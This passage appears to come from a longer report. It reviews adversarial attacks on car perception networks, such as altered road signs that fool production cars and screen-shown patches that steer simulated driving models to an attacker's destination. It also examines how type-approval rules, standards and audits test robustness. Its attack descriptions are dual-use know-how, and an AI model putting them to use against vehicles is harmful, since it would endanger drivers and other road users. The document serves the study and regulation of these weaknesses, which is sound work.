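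On a test track in Israel, the car drove past the printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h over several laps while the researchers recorded its output from the internal data network. About 40% of the signs fooled it, and those signs did so on almost every lap. The printed signs had been carefully selected, so the study does not show how many of the original 1,500 would have worked.

The 40% reported by Morgulis and colleagues also includes signs that froze the recognition system for about a minute, for reasons they could not determine. They counted an attack as a failure if the car did not react to the sign. Wang and colleagues, in the later study of four cars, were trying to hide signs, so they would have counted the same behaviour as a success. The two rates, 40% and 6.67%, therefore measure different things, on cars several model years apart. Still, screening may account for much of the gap. Wang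 and colleagues tried six ready-made patterns per function, whereas Morgulis and colleagues began with 1,500 and discarded nearly all of them before testing on the track.

### Leading a driving model off its route

End-to-end models have no separate tracker or sign memory to examine. *UniAda* tested such models on stored frames. *Beyond Crash* tested a moving car in simulation, with an attacker who could react to the car's movements.

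In the study's scenario, the attacker drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim with a screen on the back of the attacking car. Before the drive, the attacker computes patches for five steering angles, which are 18° and 6° to either side and straight ahead. This computation also alters the background and the navigation signals to make each angle as hard as possible to produce, so that the patch works under varied conditions. During the drive, a rear-facing camera measures the victim's position, and the software displays whichever patch should bring the victim back to the attacker's route. The patches do not have to be exact, because each one can correct the error left by the last.

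The researchers tested two driving models in the CARLA simulator. SimLingo is based on a vision-language model, and TCP is a smaller network that predicts a path from the camera image. An attack succeeded if the car came within about six metres of a destination chosen by the attacker. With access to the model, the attacker succeeded on 34 of 39 routes for each model. Across both models, the attack worked in 25 of 26 attempts on routes with one junction, but in only 20 of 26 on routes with three. The researchers attribute most failures to traffic lights, narrow roads and crashes of the simulation software.

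The researchers did not drive the 39 routes with a blank screen on the leading car for comparison. A model that has learned from ordinary traffic may tend to follow the vehicle in front, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the patches.

The evidence for transfer is much narrower. The researchers made patches on one version of TCP and tested them on two others, over four routes. The first followed the attacker's route to the end all four times. The second did so twice, and covered 89% and 79% of the other two routes. All three versions use the same type of image-processing network, ResNet-34, and differ mainly in the layers that turn its output into a path. The test therefore resembles an attack on a car after a software update, as the researchers intended. It does not show that patches made on TCP would steer SimLingo, let alone a production car with an unknown network.

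The researchers also ran a physical test indoors with a small model car, showing the patches on a phone screen attached to a second model car. The attacked car was supposed to drive straight ahead. A patch for turning left changed its steering to an average of 20.5° to the left, and patches for turning right produced 10° to 13° to the right. Without a patch, the average stayed within 1.4° of straight ahead. The patches evidently still work when shown on a screen and filmed by a camera at this scale. But the model car did not have to navigate a junction or choose between routes, so the physical test does not confirm the simulated hijackings.

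### What closed products hide from testers

A carmaker can record the output of every stage and see where an attack failed, but an outsider usually sees only the final display. If a car shows the correct speed limit despite stickers on the sign, its detector may have resisted them in every frame, or it may have missed the sign for most of the approach and detected it once. The network is robust only in the first case. In the second, a software update that shortened how long the car remembers a sign could expose the weakness.

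A car may also get the speed limit it displays from a map. Wang and colleagues could rule this out because they had put up their signs temporarily on a car park roof, where no map would list them. On a public road, a tester would have to find out whether the car had read the sign or looked up the limit. The manuals and websites of 12 of the 13 brands with camera-based sign recognition mention only the camera, which is weak evidence that their cars use nothing else.

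Closed products also make it hard to search for better attacks. Morgulis and colleagues had no access to the system's scores or the car's camera images, so they filmed the track with a separate dashboard camera. The recognition system worked only while the car was moving, so they could not test it by placing the car in front of the television. Since each query would require another drive past a sign, outside testers mostly try patterns developed beforehand on a substitute model.

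A low transfer rate is weak evidence of robustness, partly because the substitute may match the car poorly. The 6.67% rate is also an average over patterns, and an attacker needs only one that works. The study of four cars tried just six patterns on each of five functions. If a function counts as vulnerable when any pattern defeats it, the study found one vulnerable function, and trying more patterns could only have kept that count the same or raised it.

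## What approval rules ask for and what a test result can prove

In the European Union and many other countries, a carmaker needs type approval from a government authority before it can sell a new model. The authority must approve or reject the model on incomplete evidence, such as three drives past each altered sign. Binding regulations specify what the carmaker must show. Standards, mostly from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), are voluntary and describe how engineers can produce the evidence.

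### Which standard covers which failure

When a car misreads a speed limit sign, the relevant standard depends on the cause. If a camera cable was damaged, the error falls under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, which covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. If every part worked as designed but the network misread the sign because of fog, the relevant standard is ISO 21448, which covers functions that perform insufficiently without any fault. If somebody put stickers on the sign, engineers would turn to ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard. None of these standards or the other documents in the table sets a minimum robust accuracy.

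| Document | Subject | What it asks about a network's robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | No specific test or threshold |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Functions that perform insufficiently without a fault | No specific test or threshold |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Cybersecurity engineering for vehicles | A threat analysis, no threshold |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in series-production road vehicles | Metrics and thresholds that each project justifies for itself |
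| ISO/IEC 24029 series (from 2021) | Robustness of neural networks in any industry | Assessment methods, including formal verification, but no pass mark |
| UN Regulation 155 | Type approval for cybersecurity | "Appropriate and sufficient testing" of security measures, no threshold |
| UN rules on automated driving systems (2026) | Vehicles that can perform the whole driving task | Evidence within a safety case, with little reliance on fixed pass marks |

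*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) gives no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk because, according to its introduction, the uses of AI in cars vary too widely and the technology changes too quickly. It instead offers principles that each project uses to write its own assurance argument. It includes clauses on quantitative targets and threshold design, so a carmaker that follows it may well set numerical criteria, but has to justify them. ISO already lists the document for revision.

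In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) consider ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning. They recommend assessing safety and security together, because a network that reacts strongly to small input changes can fail by accident, and an attacker can also exploit it.

The two assessments use different criteria. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still control the car. These ratings combine into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers rate a threat by its impact and by how feasible the attack is. How often a situation arises is a useful criterion for fog, but less so for an attack, because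 the attacker can choose the time and place.

Pavlitska and colleagues, for example, rate the risk of a sticker on a vehicle that makes a network see an empty road. They rate its impact as high and its feasibility as medium, because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle, and the overall risk as high. These ratings are their own judgement. The tests on production cars suggest that feasibility also depends on whether the pattern transfers to the car's network and keeps working throughout the approach, but their table includes neither factor.

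### Cybersecurity approval under UN Regulation 155

UN Regulation 155 comes closer to requiring adversarial tests than any other binding rule already in force. *UN Regulation No. 155* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2025) requires the carmaker to assess the risks to a vehicle type exhaustively, protect the vehicle against them and test whether the protection works. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle itself or together with the carmaker, sampling the security measures with a focus on high risks. It must refuse approval if the carmaker's own testing was inadequate, but the regulation does not define how much testing is enough.

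It is also unclear whether the regulation covers a sticker on a road sign. Its threat annex deals mostly with servers, wireless connections, software updates and malicious messages. One entry names interference with sensors, which would cover a laser aimed at a lidar or a light pulsed at a camera. A sticker does not interfere with the camera, which records it correctly. The regulation also defines cyber security as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and a road sign is not such a component.

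However, the carmaker must also consider any relevant risk that the annex does not list. An authority could therefore ask for tests with altered signs, and a carmaker could argue that the regulation does not require them.

The carmaker must give the authority enough information for its checks, even if it is a trade secret, and the authority must keep it confidential. This gives an auditor some basis for requesting access to a network, although the regulation does not mention weights or gradients.

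### The UN rules on automated driving systems

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, which can perform the whole driving task without a human driver. Both have largely the same technical requirements. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries incorporate into their own law. If a country decides it cannot do this, it must notify the forum and give the reason, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency. The other is a UN Regulation for type approval, under which participating countries recognise each other's approvals. It covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

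The type-approval regulation is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the framework would take effect in roughly one month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation is adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, and it enters into force on the day of adoption, which would be around the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The notice also puts the number 185 in square brackets, which marks it as provisional.

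Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The manufacturer must support it with results from simulation, test tracks and real roads (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

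UN News also reported that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. This standard could cover adversarial inputs without naming them. A competent driver can still read a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so a car that fails to stop for it would arguably fall short of the standard.

Cybersecurity still appears to fall mainly under Regulation 155. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article from a vehicle security company, says the new rules make cybersecurity a duty throughout the vehicle's life, consistent with Regulation 155 and with Regulation 156 on software updates. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit, in line with Regulation 155 where it applies. A sticker that misleads the network does not alter the control unit, so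 it is again unclear whether it would count as such a threat.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, other proposals for the guidance would let authorities run confirmatory tests inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it, and use simulation. According to one proposal, no single measure can reliably show how completely a manufacturer has tested its system, a problem that neuron coverage also has.

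The new rules do not apply to driver assistance. The sign displays in the four production cars only inform the driver, so a similar display in a new car would not need a safety case under these rules.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It gives no figures, and it applies to type-approved cars only indirectly. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) explains how this worked in the European Commission's 2021 proposal. The proposal listed the EU's vehicle approval laws among those it affected, but left specific requirements for driver assistance and automated driving to later acts under those laws.

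Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 15 still does not bind carmakers directly, but the Commission must take it into account when it writes detailed vehicle rules on AI safety components. The 2026 amendments would make Article 15 bind carmakers directly only if they removed the exception for vehicle approval law, which a carmaker would need to check in the amended text.

Even the indirect route applies only to safety components, and it is unclear which parts of a car qualify. The proposal included any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety, which would cover most of an automated car's perception software. EU machinery law uses the same term for parts that a machine can work without, such as an emergency stop. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that this narrower meaning does not suit automated cars, because nearly every part that matters for safety is also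 necessary for driving. They want lawmakers to clarify which AI systems count as safety components.

### An audit of a sign classifier

The rules don't set the numbers, so someone has to choose them for each system. The car supplier ZF, the German security agency BSI and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik tried this in a joint project. BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022) describes the project as an attempt to develop requirements, test methods and tools for AI-specific risks, because suitable standards were missing.

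Alagarswamy and colleagues drew up 50 requirements and applied three of them to a traffic sign classifier. They chose traffic sign classification from ten driving functions because it was comparatively simple, although they rated its safety relevance as low. They trained the classifier, a widely used image network called ResNet-18, on the German sign dataset GTSRB without adding altered pictures. For each requirement, the auditors chose and justified any necessary parameters, described the procedure and gave a verdict.

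| Requirement | Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | Simulated heavy rain on 2,580 pictures, required accuracy above 90% | 79% | Fail |
| Same requirement, second test | PGD with a budget of 0.3, required accuracy above 90% | 21% | Fail |
| Training, test and evaluation data are independent | Review of documents, code and data | Three separate datasets | Pass |
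| The model's decisions can be explained | Maps of the most influential image areas, 60 pictures per class | The centre of the picture mattered most | Pass |

The classifier passed the explanation test, but this is weak evidence that it is safe. GTSRB images show little besides the sign, which is usually in the middle, so most classifiers trained on them would probably pass, including ones that fail in rain.

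The rain result is so far below the threshold that chance cannot explain the gap, since the sampling error with 2,580 pictures is only about 1.6 percentage points either way. But the verdict depends on the threshold, and the classifier would have passed at 75%. Alagarswamy and colleagues offered 90% only as an example. They thought it sufficient for an assistance system in Germany, where heavy rain is common, and said that a real audit would need experts to justify the threshold.

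The verdict also depends on how strong the simulated rain is. The auditors used a ready-made filter and noted that experts would have to judge whether its drops were realistic. They did not report accuracy on unaltered pictures, so it is unclear how much of the 21% error rate the rain caused.

An average can also hide a dangerous weakness. If the 2,580 pictures are split equally among the 43 sign classes, with 60 in each, a classifier that reads 39 classes perfectly and never recognises the other four scores 90.7% and passes, even though one of those four could be the stop sign. A minimum score for each class would prevent this, and a stricter minimum for the most important signs would be better.

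### How the budget decides the verdict

The PGD result is harder to interpret, because Alagarswamy and colleagues gave the budget as 0.3 without stating the norm or the pixel scale. If 0.3 is an ℓ∞ budget on a scale from 0 to 1, every value may change by up to 76 steps out of 255, which is more than nine times the common budget of 8 and easy for people to notice. If it is an ℓ2 budget on the same scale, spreading it evenly over a 32 × 32 colour picture allows each value to change by only about 1.4 steps.

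The first reading is more likely, since PGD tests often use ℓ∞ and the auditors cite Mądry and colleagues, who used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 for handwritten digits. But an ordinarily trained classifier would usually lose nearly all its accuracy at a much smaller ℓ∞ budget, so an accuracy of 21% suggests that the attack's search was short or that the budget was on a different scale. The auditors did not report the number of steps or restarts, which could settle this.

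Suppose a tester measures a classifier's robust accuracy at several ℓ∞ budgets and finds 93% at 1/255, 86% at 2/255, 64% at 4/255 and 20% at 8/255. With a threshold of 90%, the classifier passes only at 1/255. Lowering the threshold to 80% lets it pass at 2/255, and lowering it to 60% lets it pass at 4/255. A carmaker that may choose both the budget and the threshold can almost always find a combination that its network passes.

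Even if a rule fixes the threshold and the budget, the tester still chooses how to search for adversarial examples. With a threshold of 90%, the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained would pass under FGSM and 40-step PGD but fail under PGD with more steps and restarts within the same budget. A rule that set no minimum search effort would therefore give carmakers an incentive to test with weak attacks.

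Alagarswamy and colleagues also noted that PGD only changes stored pictures. They considered physical attacks a larger threat and more important to test, and planned to extend the audit to real hardware and test sites. A failure under PGD shows a weakness in the classifier, but it doesn't show that the car would display the wrong speed limit.

### What 3,000 trials without a failure can show

For rain, fog and other conditions that a tester can sample, statistics puts a limit on what a clean result means. If a network fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is

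(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit p on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 trials would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. A single failure raises the limit to about 0.16%.

Even an error rate of 0.1% may be too high. A car that reads 50 signs a day could misread 18 a year, and a fleet of 100,000 such cars could misread 1.8 million. Rarer failures require more testing. To show with the same confidence that a serious failure happens less than once in 100 million kilometres, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million kilometres without one.

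The calculation assumes independent trials, but neighbouring video frames look almost the same. If 3,000 frames come from 100 approaches to a sign, and the network reads each sign either correctly in all frames or wrongly in all of them, the tester has only 100 independent trials. The limit then rises to about 3%.

The result also covers only the conditions in the sample. If 60 of the 3,000 trials took place in heavy rain, the limit for heavy rain alone is 4.9%. If none took place at night, the tests set no limit for night driving. A tester must therefore plan the sample around the operational design domain, with enough trials in each condition that matters. The draft UN guidance leaves much of this to the manufacturer. One European Commission proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have the manufacturer explain how many scenarios it chose for testing the system's fallback response,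 and would remove an earlier reference to statistical methods for sample sizes.

An attacker does not sample at random, so the 0.1% limit does not apply to attacks. A tester could run 3,000 trials with random noise, or even three billion, and still miss an error that an attacker could find with a single gradient step, as in the linear example for FGSM. An attacker also needs to find such an error only once. One altered sign at a busy junction could mislead every passing car that runs the same software.

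The tester can sample pictures at random and run an adversarial search, such as PGD, around each one. If PGD finds no errors around 3,000 pictures, the tester can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of pictures from the same source are vulnerable to PGD with those settings. A stronger search might find errors around more of them. If each of the 3,000 pictures were formally proved robust, the same limit would hold for any attack within the set of changes the proofs cover.

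### Testing again after an update

When a developer retrains a network, its weights change and the old test results no longer describe it. The developer can run the new version on the same 3,000 pictures, but the result is only valid if nobody used those pictures for training or to choose between versions. Suppose a developer trains ten versions, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%. Each has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 trials. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

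1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Releasing the version that passed would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. An auditor can prevent this by keeping some test images secret and replacing them from time to time.

Reusing adversarial inputs made for the old network shows only whether they also fool the new one, so the tester has to search for new inputs against it as well. Changes outside the network, such as shortening how long the system remembers a traffic sign, can also require new tests.

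Under Regulation 155, the carmaker must notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's technical performance with respect to cybersecurity. The authority can accept the change under the existing approval or require a further assessment and new tests. Retraining a sign classifier should arguably count as such a modification if it changes the classifier's robustness to attacks, but the carmaker must test the classifier to find out. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on retraining, renewed validation and renewed approval. The rules for automated driving systems may still develop, since GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN working group listed "system updates and thresholds" as a future topic in May 2026.

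An unchanged network may also need new tests, because a newly published attack can lower its measured robust accuracy. Under UNECE Regulation 155, carmakers must report at least once a year on new attacks and confirm that their protective measures still work. For a perception network, this confirmation would mean little unless the carmaker had tested the network against the new attacks.

BSI has since begun work on a broader audit framework, the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture, or A5. It published a draft in July 2026 and invited comments until 31 August. usd's *A5* (2026), an article from a German security consultancy, describes the first criteria as a baseline that does not depend on the technology or the application. The audit method follows ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance engagements, and BSI's existing C5 scheme for cloud services.

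Because the baseline applies to any AI system, it is unlikely to specify how accurately a car must read signs in rain. An auditor could use it to check whether a carmaker has a sound process for testing and updating its network, but someone would still have to set the budgets and thresholds. The sign classifier audit had the same problem with requirements written specifically for vehicles.

### Fixed thresholds and safety cases

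Supporters of fixed thresholds can argue that the verdict on the sign classifier would easily change with the test's parameters. If the law set those parameters, every carmaker would face the same test, an authority could refuse approval without winning an argument about what is sufficient, and outsiders could compare cars. Safety cases are harder to compare, and the company that writes one has an interest in the outcome and knows far more about the system than the assessor does.

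The argument against thresholds is that developers design for the test. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that traditional vehicle regulations set tests and pass criteria for only a few conditions. A carmaker could tune its system to recognise the standard dummy pedestrian without making it reliable for real people in different clothes. The networks that learned to withstand FGSM but not PGD had a similar weakness. The EU's newer rules for automated driving therefore set requirements for a wide range of conditions, and authorities can retest cars already on the market.

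Thresholds on a network's output also don't account for the rest of the car. A classifier with 79% accuracy in rain may be acceptable if the car only displays the speed limit, but not if the car uses it to set its speed. A safety case can account for this difference. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, describes the UN approach as avoiding a single bright-line performance metric.

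But a safety case can also make a weak system look safe if its assumptions are wrong. Suppose a carmaker argues that its car checks every sign against a map. The classifier is wrong for 21% of signs in heavy rain, and the map is wrong for 2%. If these errors are independent, both sources are wrong for only

0.21 × 0.02 = 0.42%

of signs. This may be a reasonable estimate for rain. An attacker, however, could choose a temporary sign at roadworks that no map lists, and then the map provides no protection at all. An assessor has to notice that the argument treats an attack like bad weather, which requires expertise and enough access to test the claim.

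The European Union already combines the two approaches for fully automated vehicles. Its type-approval rule sets performance requirements and tests, and manufacturers must also submit documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk. China's representative likewise told a UN working party that her country's regulation builds on the global draft but adds more detailed provisions. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the UN rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

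Authorities have a strong case for setting fixed minimums for weather and other natural conditions. They can define fog by visibility in metres, sample it and require a minimum accuracy for each important class of sign or road user. For adversarial inputs, fixing the test procedure makes more sense than fixing the result. A rule could require several perturbation budgets, a minimum search effort and a search adapted to the system's defences, and the carmaker would then have to explain in its safety case why the remaining errors are acceptable in that car. A universal minimum robust accuracy would be premature, because it would depend on a perturbation budget that excludes most stickers, and nobody has shown how it relates to accidents. Authorities could add a few physical tests with fixed outcomes, such as stopping at an altered stop sign, and change the patterns regularly so that carmakers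 cannot prepare for them.

Regulation 155 already gives authorities a way to agree on such minimums. Before an authority grants its first approval, it must share its assessment methods with the other authorities, in enough detail to show what minimum performance levels it has adopted. The others then have 14 days to comment. If the authorities cannot resolve their differences, a UN working party must agree on a common interpretation, which they must all follow.
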